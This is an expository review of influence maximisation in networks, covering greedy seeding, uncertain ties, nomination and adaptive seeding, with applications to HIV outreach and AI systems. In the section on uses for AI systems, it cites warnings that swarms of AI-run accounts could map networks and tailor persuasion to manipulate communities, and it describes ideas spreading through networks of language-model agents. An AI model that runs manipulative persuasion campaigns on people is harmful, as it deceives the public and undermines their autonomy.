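# Choosing whom to influence when the network is uncertain: influence maximisation in stages and its use for AI systems

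## What is influence maximisation, and where would an AI system use it?

Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing a few members of a network to contact so that an idea, a product or a habit spreads to as many of the others as possible. A company might give free samples to a handful of customers and hope they recommend the product to others. A health service might train a few young people to pass on advice about HIV. In both cases the planner can reach only a small group directly and relies on word of mouth for the rest. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the early 2000s. It now concerns AI systems because they can choose whom to contact, talk to those people, and be members of the network themselves.

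The problem came out of marketing. In *Mining the Network Value of Customers*, Domingos and Richardson (2001) pointed out that companies valued each customer by what that customer would buy and ignored whom the customer would persuade. They defined a customer's network value as the expected profit from sales to the people she influences, directly or through others. Marketing to a customer may be worthwhile even if it costs more than she will ever spend, because her friends may listen to her. It may also waste money on a profitable customer whose friends would have won her over anyway. They tried the idea on 2.8 million film ratings from a recommendation site, searching for good sets of customers by trial and improvement, with no guarantee of coming close to the best set.

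*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) gave the problem the form that researchers still use. The network is a graph, made up of nodes (the members) and the ties between them. A tie can run one way, so that A influences B but not the reverse, and a mutual friendship counts as two one-way ties. The planner chooses k nodes to contact directly, called seeds, and aims to make the average number of influenced nodes as large as possible.

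### How influence spreads in the model

The answer depends on how influence spreads. The most common assumption is that it spreads as an independent cascade. At the start, only the seeds are influenced. Each newly influenced node then gets one chance to influence each neighbour that is still uninfluenced, and it succeeds with a fixed probability p, the propagation probability of that tie. All attempts are independent. Influenced nodes stay influenced, and the process stops at the first step that influences no new nodes.

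The main alternative is the linear threshold model, in which each neighbour of a node has a weight (the weights total at most 1) and the node has a random threshold between 0 and 1. The node becomes influenced once the combined weight of its influenced neighbours reaches that threshold.

Under either model, the spread of a seed set S, written σ(S), is the expected number of influenced nodes at the end, seeds included. It equals the sum of every node's probability of ending up influenced.

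An example network has six people, A to F. A has one-way ties to B, C and D, and E has one-way ties to D and F. For every tie, p is 0.5. The table gives each person's chance of ending up influenced.

| Seeds | A | B | C | D | E | F | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A and E | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.25 |

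Together, A and E reach 4.25, less than the 4.5 their separate effects add up to, because both have a tie to D. D is missed only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so D's chance of being reached is 0.75 and not 1. E reaches 2 alone but adds only 1.75 once A is a seed. The planner therefore has to choose the seeds jointly, as Zhang (2026) stresses in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*, rather than rank people by prominence and take the top k.

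### Why the best seeds are hard to find, and what greedy selection achieves

Six nodes are easy to check by hand, but a planner choosing 6 people out of 150 has about 14 billion groups to compare. Kempe and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it exactly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method. There is therefore probably no fast way to find the best group every time. Their proof uses one member of that family, Set Cover, which asks whether some k sets out of a collection contain every item between them. It builds a network with a node for each set and each item, and links each set to its items with p = 1. Finding the best k seeds in this network answers the Set Cover question.

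Even the spread of a single seed set is hard to calculate. Each tie may or may not carry influence, so a network with 100 ties has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes. *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization* (Požar, 2026) proves that the exact calculation is #P-hard (as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem) even if influence travels only three steps. Planners therefore simulate the cascade many times and average the results. *Fast and Scalable Influence Estimation in the Independent Cascade Model* (Požar and Krész, 2026) gives about 10,000 runs per seed set as common practice. With that many runs, the standard error on any one node's estimated chance of being influenced is half a percentage point or less.

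The usual way to choose seeds is greedy selection. It first picks the node with the largest spread, then repeatedly adds the node that raises the spread most given the seeds already chosen, until the budget runs out. In the example, it picks A and then E, which is the best pair.

Greedy selection does not always find the best pair of seeds. Suppose X is certain to influence nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4, Y is certain to influence 1, 2 and 5, and Z is certain to influence 3, 4 and 6. Greedy selection takes X first because its spread is 5, counting the seed itself, against 4 for Y or Z. Adding Y or Z then brings the total to 7, but Y and Z together would have reached 8.

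Kempe and colleagues showed that the loss has a limit. Greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible spread, about 63%, where e is the constant 2.718... The result needs two facts about the spread function. One is that an extra seed never lowers the spread. The other is that the spread is submodular, the technical term for diminishing returns: if the set T contains all of S and perhaps more, then for any node v outside T

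σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T).

E's fall from 2 to 1.75 is an example of this. To prove it for the independent cascade in general, Kempe and colleagues imagined tossing the coin for every tie before the process begins and keeping only the ties whose toss succeeds. A node is then influenced exactly when a path of surviving ties leads to it from a seed. For any one set of tosses, a new seed adds only the nodes it can reach that earlier seeds cannot. Having more earlier seeds can only reduce the number of such nodes. This is true for every set of tosses, so it is also true for the average.

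The 63% comes from a 1978 result by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. At any stage, there is a gap between the spread so far and the spread of the best k seeds. Adding all k of those seeds would close the gap, so by diminishing returns at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it alone. The greedy choice does at least as well as that seed. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of it, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

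This is a lower bound relative to the best that k seeds could do under the same model, not relative to the size of the network. It assumes that the planner computes each gain exactly. If the planner estimates gains by simulation, the bound drops slightly, but more simulation can make the drop arbitrarily small. A better bound for all networks is unlikely. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (Seddighin, 2026) notes that beating 1 − 1/e is NP-hard on directed graphs in general, although other researchers have beaten it on undirected graphs.

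Kempe and colleagues compared greedy selection with contacting the hubs, the nodes with the most ties. They used a network of 10,748 physicists, with ties between the roughly 53,000 pairs who had written papers together. Under the linear threshold model, greedy selection reached about 18% more physicists than picking the hubs, and over 40% more than picking those at the shortest average distance from everyone else. Many of the hubs were close together, so contacting all of them was redundant. But the influence was simulated, and the researchers used the same model to choose the greedy seeds and to score them, so the 18% gain depends on the model being right.

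Since then, most progress has been in speed. The fastest methods with a guarantee work backwards from a node picked at random. They toss the coins on the ties leading towards it and record every node that could have reached it. After many repetitions, the share of records that contain at least one seed, multiplied by the number of nodes, estimates the spread. Greedy selection then only has to find seeds that appear in as many records as possible. In September 2026, Seddighin and Zhang independently published versions whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, whatever the budget (Zhang worked out the algorithm and proofs with the AI model GPT-6 Astra). Požar has run faster approximations, which give up the guarantee, on networks of up to 2.39 million nodes. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for a planner who already has the graph and the probabilities.

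### What the classic version takes for granted

The classic version of influence maximisation assumes that the planner knows every tie and the propagation probability on each, which is a large assumption. It also assumes that the planner chooses all the seeds in one round and that every seed is certain to become influenced.

*Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (Yadav, 2018) describes a setting where most of this fails. Homeless shelters in Los Angeles train a few young people as "peer leaders", who pass on advice about HIV to their friends. Staff can manage only three or four youths in a session, so they hold several sessions in sequence. They can't see how the advice spreads between sessions, so they may give a later place to someone who has already heard it. They are certain of some friendships and only suspect others, and some of the youths they pick are unwilling to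 pass anything on.

Small errors of this kind can change which person is the better first seed. In the six-person example, it is A. If A's ties to B and C turn out not to exist, A's spread falls to 1.5, and E is better with a spread of 2. If the ties are real but A turns up only half the time, A's average spread is 1.25, and E is again better.

The probabilities also matter. Kempe and colleagues did not measure theirs but tried several values on the physicists' network. With p at 1%, each seed brought in only about three others. With p at 10%, one well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network, further hubs added next to nothing, and beyond twelve seeds, choosing at random did better than choosing hubs. A planner who has p wrong by a factor of ten may therefore pick the wrong shortcut for choosing seeds. The form of the models is also open to doubt. Yadav (2019) remarks in *Influence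 Maximization for Social Good* that researchers had favoured the independent cascade and linear threshold models for their mathematical elegance, without validating them in the real world.

The assumption about seeds is the easiest of the four to relax, at least in theory. Kempe and colleagues extended their analysis to campaigns in which contacting someone only raises their chance of being influenced, and a modified greedy method still came arbitrarily close to the 63% floor. Uncertain ties and repeated rounds are harder to handle, because the planner should use what it learns in one round to choose whom to contact in the next.

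### Three uses for an AI system

An AI system might face this problem when planning a human campaign, running its own campaign, or campaigning among other AI systems. The same mathematics applies in all three cases, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

An AI system can do the planning while people make the contact. The software takes in the friendship network and proposes names. The field-tested systems work this way. At the Los Angeles shelters, staff invited and trained the proposed youths, who then talked to their friends in their own words. Yadav's software treated the choice as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting in steps when the true state is only partly seen. The field results are evidence of how well software picks people, but hardly any evidence of how well it would persuade them.

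An AI system could also contact people itself. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI-run accounts that could map social networks, find receptive communities and adapt their appeals to each. This is a projection from existing capabilities, not a field result. The budget in the classic problem matters because contacts are scarce, but an operator running thousands of AI personas, as Schroeder and colleagues envisage, would be limited more by attention and trust than by the number of messages it could send. They also expect that such a system might work from the edges of a network, where early mobilisation often begins, so it would not necessarily target the hubs.

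In the remaining use, the nodes are AI agents too, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks and exchange messages. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that such agents already work together on shared code and meet in online marketplaces and on social networks built for AIs. In a large team, outsiders can contact only the few agents with outward-facing jobs, so an outside idea can reach the others only if those few relay it. This resembles the situation of a planner with a handful of seeds, though a language model reading a colleague's message may not behave like a node with a fixed, independent chance of conversion.

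Researchers have begun to apply the seeding rules to AI systems anyway. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses the structure of five small Twitter networks, of 18 to 42 nodes, with a language-model agent at each node. The most-followed agent is the persuader, a practice for which the paper cites Kempe and colleagues. With only one seed, there is no overlap between seeds, so choosing the most-followed node is a reasonable shortcut. When the researchers added a second persuader, they chose one relatively far from the first.

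## How much of the network must be known before choosing?

Planners who work with real groups rarely have a complete map of the network. Yadav, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Using Social Networks to Aid Homeless Shelters*, took friendships from Facebook contact lists because face-to-face interviews had cost shelters thousands of dollars and taken many months. Two youths who were friends in person but not on Facebook therefore had no tie in the data. Some people may also be missing entirely, since the lists covered only youths who had signed up. *Efficient Influence Maximization Under Network Uncertainty* treats this as a separate problem, in which the planner sees one part of the network, can choose seeds only there, and has a list of possible structures for the rest, each with a probability.

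As at the Los Angeles shelters, the planner may also not know who has already heard the message or who will agree to take part. Asking questions in advance can identify missing ties and people, but it can't settle either of these points. *Please be an Influencer?* (Yadav, Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018) accounts for the chance that an invited youth declines. The strength of influence along each tie may also be unknown, which calls for other methods.

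### What ignorance of the ties can cost

Yadav and colleagues proved that a planner who doesn't know which ties exist may do almost arbitrarily badly. Suppose any of n people may have a one-way tie to any other. Each possible tie exists with probability u = 0.5, and influence always passes along a tie that exists (p = 1). The planner picks one seed, and influence travels one step. Since everyone looks the same to the planner, the choice of seed can only be a guess.

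Now suppose the true network is a star: one person, the centre, has ties to all the others, and the others have no outgoing ties. With probability 1/n the planner picks the centre and reaches all n people. Otherwise the seed reaches nobody else. The expected spread is

(1/n) × n + ((n − 1)/n) × 1 = 2 − 1/n.

With 100 people that is 1.99, while a planner who knew the network would reach all 100. The ratio of the first number to the second falls towards zero as n grows, even with unlimited computing power. Formally, no algorithm can guarantee a fraction n^(−1+ε) of the full-knowledge result for any ε above zero.

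The theorem compares results with what a planner could achieve knowing the true network, not with the best policy available without that knowledge. No planner without it could have beaten 1.99 in this example. The theorem therefore measures the value of information and does not show a flaw in any planning method.

The star was also picked by hand as the true network. If the true network were instead drawn from the planner's own beliefs, each pair among the 100 people would have a 50% chance of being connected. A person chosen at random would then reach about 50 people in one step and the best-connected person about 63, so a random choice would achieve about 80% of what full knowledge allows. The loss is catastrophic only when the spread depends on a few hubs and nothing in the data indicates who they are.

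### Asking people to name a friend

In the star, the planner can find the centre 99 times in 100 by asking one random person whom they listen to. Seeding whoever that person names raises the expected spread from 1.99 to at least 99.

Nomination, which *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (Chin, Eckles and Ugander, 2018) calls one-hop targeting, means picking people at random and seeding a random friend of each. It favours well-connected people because someone with 20 friends can be named by 20 people, while someone with one friend can be named by only one. This is related to the friendship paradox, which is that, on average, your friends have more friends than you do.

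Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, set out the mathematics. Let m be the average number of ties per person and σ² the variance. Someone who picks a tie at random and follows it to one end will arrive at a person with, on average,

m + σ²/m

ties. The more unequal the network, the bigger the gain. Nomination gives a slightly different average, because it starts from a random person and not from a random tie. That average is also never below m, and it equals m only if every tie joins two people with equally many ties. In a star of 100 people with mutual friendships, the average person has 1.98 ties, the person at the end of a random tie has 50, and a random person's friend has 98.

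Real networks are less extreme. Lee and Jo report that among Singapore bus passengers, a random passenger had been in contact with 239 others on average, while a random contact of that passenger had been in contact with 442. The advantage was much smaller in 176 Honduran villages, where people had 6.89 friends on average and their friends had 8.40.

Nomination can also bring in people whom the planner could not otherwise contact. *Scalable Methods for Adaptively Seeding a Social Network* (2015) found that random friends of users who followed a topic on Facebook were better seeds than the best of those users chosen by standard rules. But the comparison used the number of ties as a stand-in for influence and assumed every friend would agree to take part.

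*Influence maximization under limited network information* (Ou, Buskens and colleagues, 2022) adds a second round of questions. A random 15% of the members each name one connection, the people named report how many ties they have, and the planner seeds those with the most. The researchers simulated this on ten real networks, using a linear threshold model in which everyone has the same threshold and one influenced friend is often not enough to influence someone.

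With equal numbers of seeds, the extra round beat plain nomination on all ten networks. With 50% more seeds, plain nomination caught up on a few networks but still fell short on half. Ou and colleagues also tested a method that counts the ties of a random 30% of members and seeds those with the most. Seeding high-degree neighbours did better than this method in nearly every setting on the seven online networks, which had 1,000 to 7,600 nodes. In some settings it reached almost everyone, while the other method's cascade hardly started.

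It did slightly worse than that rival in the three offline groups: a primary school, a high school and the visitors to a science gallery. Ties in these groups are spread more evenly, so searching for hubs helps less. Each group had fewer than 250 members, which makes these three the most similar of the ten to a homeless shelter. Ou and colleagues did not compare any of the methods with the best seeds under full knowledge, so it is unclear how much better a method could do.

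Nomination seems to work well when the data are poor. In a vaccination simulation that Lee and Jo describe, choosing the people with the most recorded ties worked best when few nodes were missing, but variants of nomination did better once more than half were missing.

### Spreading the seeds across communities

Nomination does little to prevent several seeds from coming from the same circle of friends. *Maximizing Influence in an Unknown Social Network* (Wilder, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm called ARISEN to address this problem. The planner can survey a random person or a friend of someone already surveyed, and each person surveyed lists all their ties. The aim is to survey far fewer people than the network contains.

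No method can manage this on every network. Imagine a million people, of whom 14 all know one another and the rest have no ties at all. A planner who surveys 10,000 of them has an 87% chance of missing the group. Wilder and colleagues therefore assume that the network consists of communities, with many ties inside each and few between them. ARISEN then works as follows:

1. It picks more random people than there are seeds and takes a short random walk from each, moving from friend to friend.
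2. It estimates the size of the community around each starting person from the average number of ties found there. If two members of the same community have a tie with probability a, and members of different communities with probability b, a community of size s gives an average of d = sa + (n − s)b ties. Solving for the size gives s = (d − bn)/(a − b). With 1,000 people, a = 10% and b = 0.5%, an average of 15 ties points to a community of about 105. Walks visit popular people too often, so ARISEN corrects for that first.
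3. It weights each starting person by one over the estimated size. A community ten times as large turns up ten times as often, so the two effects cancel and every community gets about the same total weight.
4. It sets the weights outside the k largest communities to zero and draws k seeds at random in proportion to the rest. Each of those communities then has at least a 63% chance of getting a seed.
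5. It raises the weight of a large community if simulations suggest that a second seed there would reach more people than a first seed elsewhere.

ARISEN uses the inverse weighting because it can't determine which of its samples come from the same community. If it seeded the samples that looked largest, most of the seeds could end up in one community.

Wilder and colleagues tested ARISEN in simulations on networks of homeless youth, Indian villages and network scientists, each time taking a and b from a similar network. ARISEN surveyed 20–35% of the members and often reached 20–50% more people than the best alternative. The table shows how much further it spread influence when it had 25% fewer seeds than the alternatives.

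| Network | Seeding the best-connected friend of a random person | Moving from each seed to its best-connected friend | Surveying random people, then optimising on the ties found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless youth | 24.2% | 9.9% | 20.7% |
| Indian village | 0.03% | 6.6% | 25.7% |
| Network scientists | 4.8% | 63.9% | 35.4% |

The friend rule did well in the village, where it matched ARISEN with a third more seeds. But the planner has to find out which friend has the most ties, and at this budget that took nearly as many questions as ARISEN.

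The value of the extra knowledge depends on p. Wilder and colleagues found the largest gaps when p was small but not close to zero. If influence passes easily, almost any seeds work well. Lee and Jo describe a similar pattern in a simulation with 4,522 wireless devices. Probe messages hopped between devices at random, and the planner seeded the 50 devices the messages visited most. Those seeds reached 51% more devices than random seeds did when p was 0.5%, but only 14% more when p was 5%.

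Some methods appear to need much less of the network. *How to Maximize the Spread of Social Influence* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that a method called IMUG reached 60–90% of the spread achieved with full knowledge of the network when only 1–10% of it was known. But as Wilder and colleagues point out, IMUG's planner sees everyone whom its earlier seeds influenced. Seeing this reveals a lot about the network, and in health work privacy rules and the law often forbid such observation.

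### Guarantees for any network

ARISEN's guarantee depends on the network having communities. In *Seeding with Costly Network Information*, Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues (2019) wanted a guarantee for any network with mutual ties and the same p on every tie. They analysed two kinds of question.

An edge query asks a person for one of their ties. The planner starts with a random set of people and has each of them reveal each tie with probability p. The people they name do the same, and so on, until nobody new is named or the group passes a size limit. This produces one simulated cascade, and the planner repeats the process many times from the same starting people.

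Each connected group in a simulation scores one point for every starting person in it, and a person's total is the sum of their groups' scores across the simulations. Someone whose groups contain three, two and one starting people in three simulations has a total of six. The planner seeds the person with the highest total, sets the score of every group containing that person to zero so that no group is counted twice, and repeats.

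A spread query is a small real campaign. The planner seeds one random person, perhaps with a traceable coupon, and later sees who was reached (the cascade) but not by what route. After many such trials, the planner seeds the person who appears in the most cascades, discards the cascades containing that person, runs a fresh batch and repeats. Because ties are mutual, A's cascade is as likely to reach B as B's is to reach A, so a person who appears in many other people's cascades would reach many people as a seed. In a star network, nearly every trial starts from someone other than the centre, but any cascade that spreads more than one step must pass through the centre.

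Both methods guarantee an expected spread of at least

(1 − 1/e)L − εn,

where L is the spread of the best k seeds and ε is a margin of error that the planner chooses. The first term is the familiar 63%. The second is a fixed loss that depends on the size of the network. With 10,000 people and ε = 1%, the loss is 100 people. If the best seeds would reach 2,000, the planner is sure of at least 1,164 on average. If they would reach only 150, the guarantee is worthless.

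Leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε, the method needs about pn² + √p·n^1.5 edge queries or k² spread queries. The number of spread queries hardly grows with the size of the network. Eckles and colleagues also proved limits on what any method could do:

- **Edge queries:** if p stays fixed as the network grows, no method can guarantee a constant fraction of L without a number of queries on the order of n². Their proof uses a network of separate, tightly knit groups, a few of which are secretly joined in a ring. With 36 groups of 100 people and six of them joined, the right seed reaches 600 people and a wrong one 100. Only a few of roughly 178,000 ties show which groups are joined.
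- **Spread queries:** no method can avoid the fixed loss unless the number of queries grows in proportion to n. A small group hidden among people with no ties is again the hard case.

These results describe how the number of queries grows, but they are a poor guide to how many are needed in practice. Eckles and colleagues ran simulations on the University of Pennsylvania's Facebook network, which has 41,536 people and about 1.36 million ties, with p at 1%. For this network, the edge-query expression comes to about 18 million, many times the number of ties. For four seeds and ε = 10%, the proven bound on spread queries is about 21 million, but in the simulations about 200 were enough to match greedy selection with the complete network.

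Even 200 trial campaigns may be too many. Wilder and colleagues consider it infeasible to run many campaigns with little direct benefit in a field like HIV prevention. Eckles and colleagues add that a coupon may pass between friends more or less easily than the behaviour the planner cares about. They also calculated how many queries to make. When a seed cost 10, a query cost 1 and each person reached brought in 0.1, the most profitable plan they tried used four seeds and 44 queries.

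### Using the data already at hand

A planner with records of earlier cascades may not need to run trials. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (Spaeh, Haris and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of seeds by the average number of people it could have reached along the recorded paths. Its algorithm is the first for this task with both a guarantee close to 63% of the best possible score and a running time nearly proportional to the size of the records. *Offline Learning for Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) also chooses seeds from past cascades when the network is unknown. Using past cascades suits online platforms, which can log who shared what. It is less useful for a shelter that has never run a campaign, and people who appear in no record cannot receive a score.

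Other researchers train software to choose whom to survey, instead of using hand-written rules like ARISEN's. *Influence Maximization in Unknown Social Networks* (2020) does this with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. *CLAIM* (2021) also learns which person to ask next, then runs ordinary greedy selection on the part of the network it has uncovered.

Niu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SP-GCRL*, train a system to choose seeds from incomplete data without asking any questions. They deleted half the ties and hid half the node information in eight networks. On a network of 5,908 politicians' pages, their system reached about 14% more nodes than the next-best method with ten seeds, but less than 1% more with fifty. The scores look noisy, because the reported spread of random seeds on that network fell from 175 to 124 when the number of seeds rose from 40 to 50, although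 extra seeds can't reduce the true average. The paper also reports no comparison with seeds chosen on the intact networks, so its results don't show how much the missing data reduced the spread.

Link prediction guesses missing ties from the ties on record, for example by assuming that two people with many friends in common are more likely to be friends themselves. *Influence Prediction in Collaboration Networks* (2025) used it to complete networks of researchers, then chose seeds on the completed networks. These seeds often spread influence as far as seeds chosen on the original network, and sometimes further. Seeds from the completed networks could do better because the selection rules were shortcuts that don't always find the best seeds. The best possible seeds on the true network would spread influence at least as far as any chosen on a predicted one.

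The guesses can be systematically wrong. *Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks* (2026) warns that in covert networks, the people at highest risk avoid channels that others can observe. This hides their ties, so software that learns from the visible ties may underrate these people.

Yadav and colleagues used a link-prediction method called KronEM to estimate the probability that each missing friendship existed, and kept only those above a threshold as uncertain ties. Shelter staff set the threshold to keep the network from becoming implausibly dense, since earlier studies had found that homeless youth have relatively few ties to one another. The planner does not have to resolve all the uncertain ties before the first session. Staff can ask the youths who attend about their friends, which settles those youths' uncertain ties before the planner chooses the next group.

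## When does choosing in stages beat choosing all at once?

An adaptive policy chooses the next seeds based on what earlier rounds revealed, while a fixed choice sets every seed before the first contact. If waiting does no harm, the best adaptive policy can't do worse than the best fixed choice, because the planner could always ignore what it learns. The adaptive policy does better only if that information would sometimes change a later choice.

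In the earlier example of six people, A to F, a planner with two seeds gains nothing by checking who A reached before choosing the second. E is the best second seed whoever A reached, because E adds at least 1.5 people on average and nobody else adds more than 1. The spread is 4.25 either way. With a third seed, checking first does help. Choosing all three at once gives a spread of 4.75 at best, because everyone other than A and E has at least a 50% chance of having heard already. A planner that seeds A and E and then finds out who has heard can choose someone who hasn't as the third seed. There is a 91% chance that such a person exists, so the spread rises to 5.16.

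The adaptivity gap is the best adaptive spread divided by the best fixed spread with the same budget. Here it is 1 with two seeds and 1.09 with three. Theorists usually want the largest gap that any network and any budget can produce. The gap compares the best adaptive policy with the best fixed one, so it doesn't measure how well greedy selection does.

In some problems, adapting makes an enormous difference. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives the example of searching for a threshold. Someone looking for a number between 1 and 1,000 can halve the range with each question and finish in about ten, while a list of questions written in advance would take hundreds on average. The gains in influence maximisation look much smaller, and they depend on what the planner can see between rounds.

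### What the planner sees between rounds

Under full-adoption feedback, the planner waits for a seed's cascade to finish, then sees everyone it reached and which of their ties carried influence. Under myopic feedback, the planner sees only what happened on the seed's own ties. If seed A tells B and B tells C, the planner learns that A reached B but not that B reached C.

In Yadav and colleagues' model, shelter staff learn even less. They find out which of the participants' friendships exist, but not whether any advice passed along them.

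Uncertain ties need no separate theory if each influenced person gets only one chance to influence a neighbour. A tie with existence probability u and propagation probability p behaves like a tie that is certain to exist and has propagation probability u × p, until the planner learns something about it. For example, if u is 0.6 and p is 0.1, the combined probability is 6%.

### Greedy selection when the whole cascade is visible

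Adaptive greedy selection picks the seed with the largest expected gain given everything seen so far, observes the result and repeats. Golovin and Krause worked out when this is safe. Let ψ stand for the planner's observations (the seeds used so far and what it saw after each), and let Δ(v | ψ) be the number of extra people that v is then expected to add. The problem is adaptive submodular if

Δ(v | ψ) ≥ Δ(v | ψ′)

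whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ and perhaps more. In other words, further rounds never raise the expected gain from v, whatever they reveal.

Under full-adoption feedback in the independent cascade model, seeing how earlier cascades spread never makes a remaining person more valuable as a seed. When a cascade ends, every tie from someone it reached to someone it missed must have failed, and the planner has learned nothing about the ties among the people it missed. The planner therefore faces the same problem on a smaller network, with everyone reached so far deleted. Deleting people can only remove routes, so nobody who remains can be expected to reach more people than before.

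Golovin and Krause proved that adaptive greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the spread of the best adaptive policy with the same number of seeds. If the greedy method has ℓ seeds and the best policy has k, the guarantee is 1 − e^(−ℓ/k), so giving the greedy method twice as many seeds raises the guarantee to 86%. The method also tolerates some error in the planner's beliefs. If each pick offers only half of the largest available gain, the method still achieves at least 39% of the best policy's spread with the same number of seeds.

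The guarantee also applies when the planner cares about who is reached as well as how many. Golovin and Krause give the example of preferring to reach 20% of each of five groups rather than all of one group and none of the rest. If the planner instead keeps adding seeds until it reaches a quota of Q people, greedy selection needs on average at most (ln Q + 1)² times as many seeds as the best policy. For a quota of 100, that bound is about 31 times as many seeds, which is too loose to be of much practical use.

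Adaptive submodularity also saves computing time. Since gains never rise, an old estimate of someone's gain is still an upper limit, so the planner can skip anyone whose old estimate is below the best current estimate. On two sensor-placement problems with the same property, this shortcut made the calculation roughly 4 to 40 times faster.

### How large the gain can be

Suppose a planner wants to reach 1,000 people, and every possible group of 100 of them has one potential seed with ties to exactly that group. The planner can choose 100 seeds, and each seed's attempt to reach a person succeeds with probability p = 10%. The best fixed choice spreads the attempts evenly, ten to a person. Each person is missed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the campaign reaches about 651 people, not counting the seeds. An adaptive planner can aim each new seed at people who haven't heard yet, and reaches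 about 960.

As networks of this kind grow, the ratio approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. In *Adaptive Influence Maximization with Myopic Feedback*, Peng and Chen (2019) used these networks to prove that the gap can be that large under myopic feedback, and they also proved that it is never more than 4. D'Angelo, Poddar and Vinci lowered this upper bound to about 3.16 in 2021. In the standard cascade, the bound also applies to the shelters' kind of feedback, because a planner who learns only that a friendship exists knows less than one who learns whether the message passed along it.

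Full-adoption feedback is harder to analyse because two seeds' cascades may run through the same ties, so what the planner sees after choosing one seed can affect what it should expect from the other. *On Adaptivity Gaps of Influence Maximization under the Independent Cascade Model* (Chen and Peng, 2019) gives constant ceilings only for a few simple kinds of network. *Better Bounds on the Adaptivity Gap of Influence Maximization under Full-adoption Feedback* (D'Angelo, Poddar and Vinci, 2020) gives the first useful ceiling that holds for every network. *Adaptivity Gaps for Influence Maximization* (de Azevedo and Hennebelle, November 2026) improves on most of these results. The table shows the ceilings for a network of n people and a budget of k seeds.

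| Network | Earlier ceiling on the gap | Ceiling from de Azevedo and Hennebelle |
|---|---|---|
| Any network | D'Angelo and colleagues: cube root of n, rounded up | Grows like log n / log log n |
| Any network with mutual ties | D'Angelo and colleagues: cube root of n, rounded up | 5√k |
| Any network without loops | D'Angelo and colleagues: cube root of n, rounded up | 2 |
| Tree with every tie pointing towards the root | D'Angelo and colleagues: 2.31 | 2 |
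| Tree with every tie pointing away from the root | Chen and Peng: 2 | 2 |

In a network without loops, an adaptive policy with k seeds reaches at most twice as many people on average as the best fixed set of k seeds. To prove this, let S be the average number of people the best fixed set reaches. There are always at most k − 1 people whose removal leaves only pieces in which no single seed reaches more than S/k people on average. Otherwise, k separate pieces would each contain a seed that reached more than S/k, and choosing those k seeds would beat S. Some of the people an adaptive policy reaches would also have been reached by seeding the k − 1 removed people, and there are at most S of these on average. Each of the policy's k seeds adds at most S/k others on average, so the total is at most 2S.

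The proof for mutual ties relies on an inequality that mathematicians had recently proved with the help of AI systems. The inequality comes from percolation theory, the study of connections in random networks.

De Azevedo and Hennebelle also raised the largest known gap from 1.58 to about 2.62. Their construction starts from a branching tree in which only the person at the root counts, influence travels towards the root, and each tie works half the time. A failed attempt shows where the path broke, so an adaptive planner can skip everyone below the break, while a planner who chooses all the seeds at once will waste some on those people. No one yet knows whether any constant limits the gap on all networks.

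The new ceilings matter mainly for very large networks. With a billion people, the cube-root ceiling on the gap is 1,000, while the formula in de Azevedo and Hennebelle's proof gives about 20. With 150 people, about the size of the homeless youth networks, the cube root gives 6 and the new formula about 11. The gap also can't exceed the number of seeds, k, because no later seed can be expected to add more than the best first seed. The 5√k ceiling is lower than k only with more than 25 seeds. All these ceilings are for the worst case, and the gap in a typical network may be much smaller.

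### Why diminishing returns fail when only a seed's own ties are visible

Take a path from a to b to c with p = 1. The tie from a to b is certain, and the tie from b to c exists with probability u = 0.5. Influence has time to travel the whole path.

1. The planner seeds a. Person b is now certain to hear, and c has a 50% chance. Seeding c would add 0.5.
2. The planner also seeds b and sees that b has no tie to c. Person c can't have heard. Seeding c would now add 1.

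The expected gain from c has doubled after a further round, so the problem is not adaptive submodular. This can't happen under full-adoption feedback, because once a's cascade finished, the planner would have seen whether c heard. Golovin and Krause claimed in an earlier version of their paper that adaptive submodularity holds under myopic feedback, but they retracted the claim and gave a counterexample on the same three-person path.

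Yadav and colleagues state the same failure as a theorem about the shelters' problem, but the proof in their extended version contains a mistake. The proof uses a path of four people, a to d, in which the tie from a to b has already been observed to exist. With p = 1, seeding a must then influence b, so seeding b later adds nothing. The proof instead uses a 1 − ε chance that b is influenced, which gives a gain of ε. The correct gain of zero is smaller than the gain with fewer observations, which is ε², so the example is consistent with diminishing returns. The conference version states the theorem without a proof. The theorem is still true, because the three-person path is an instance of the shelters' problem.

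The failure matters because greedy selection ignores the value of the information a seed would reveal. Suppose a has a certain tie to b, b has uncertain ties (u = 0.5) to ten people, and each of those ten has ten followers. Every tie that exists carries influence, and the planner has four seeds. Seeding a reaches 57 people on average and seeding b reaches 56, so greedy selection starts with a. The planner then can't see which of b's ties exist. Each of the other three seeds goes to one of the ten, who has a 50% chance of having heard already, and the average total is 73.5. A planner who starts with b reaches one fewer person on average with the first seed, but sees which of the ten have been missed. Seeding three of those raises the average total to about 88.

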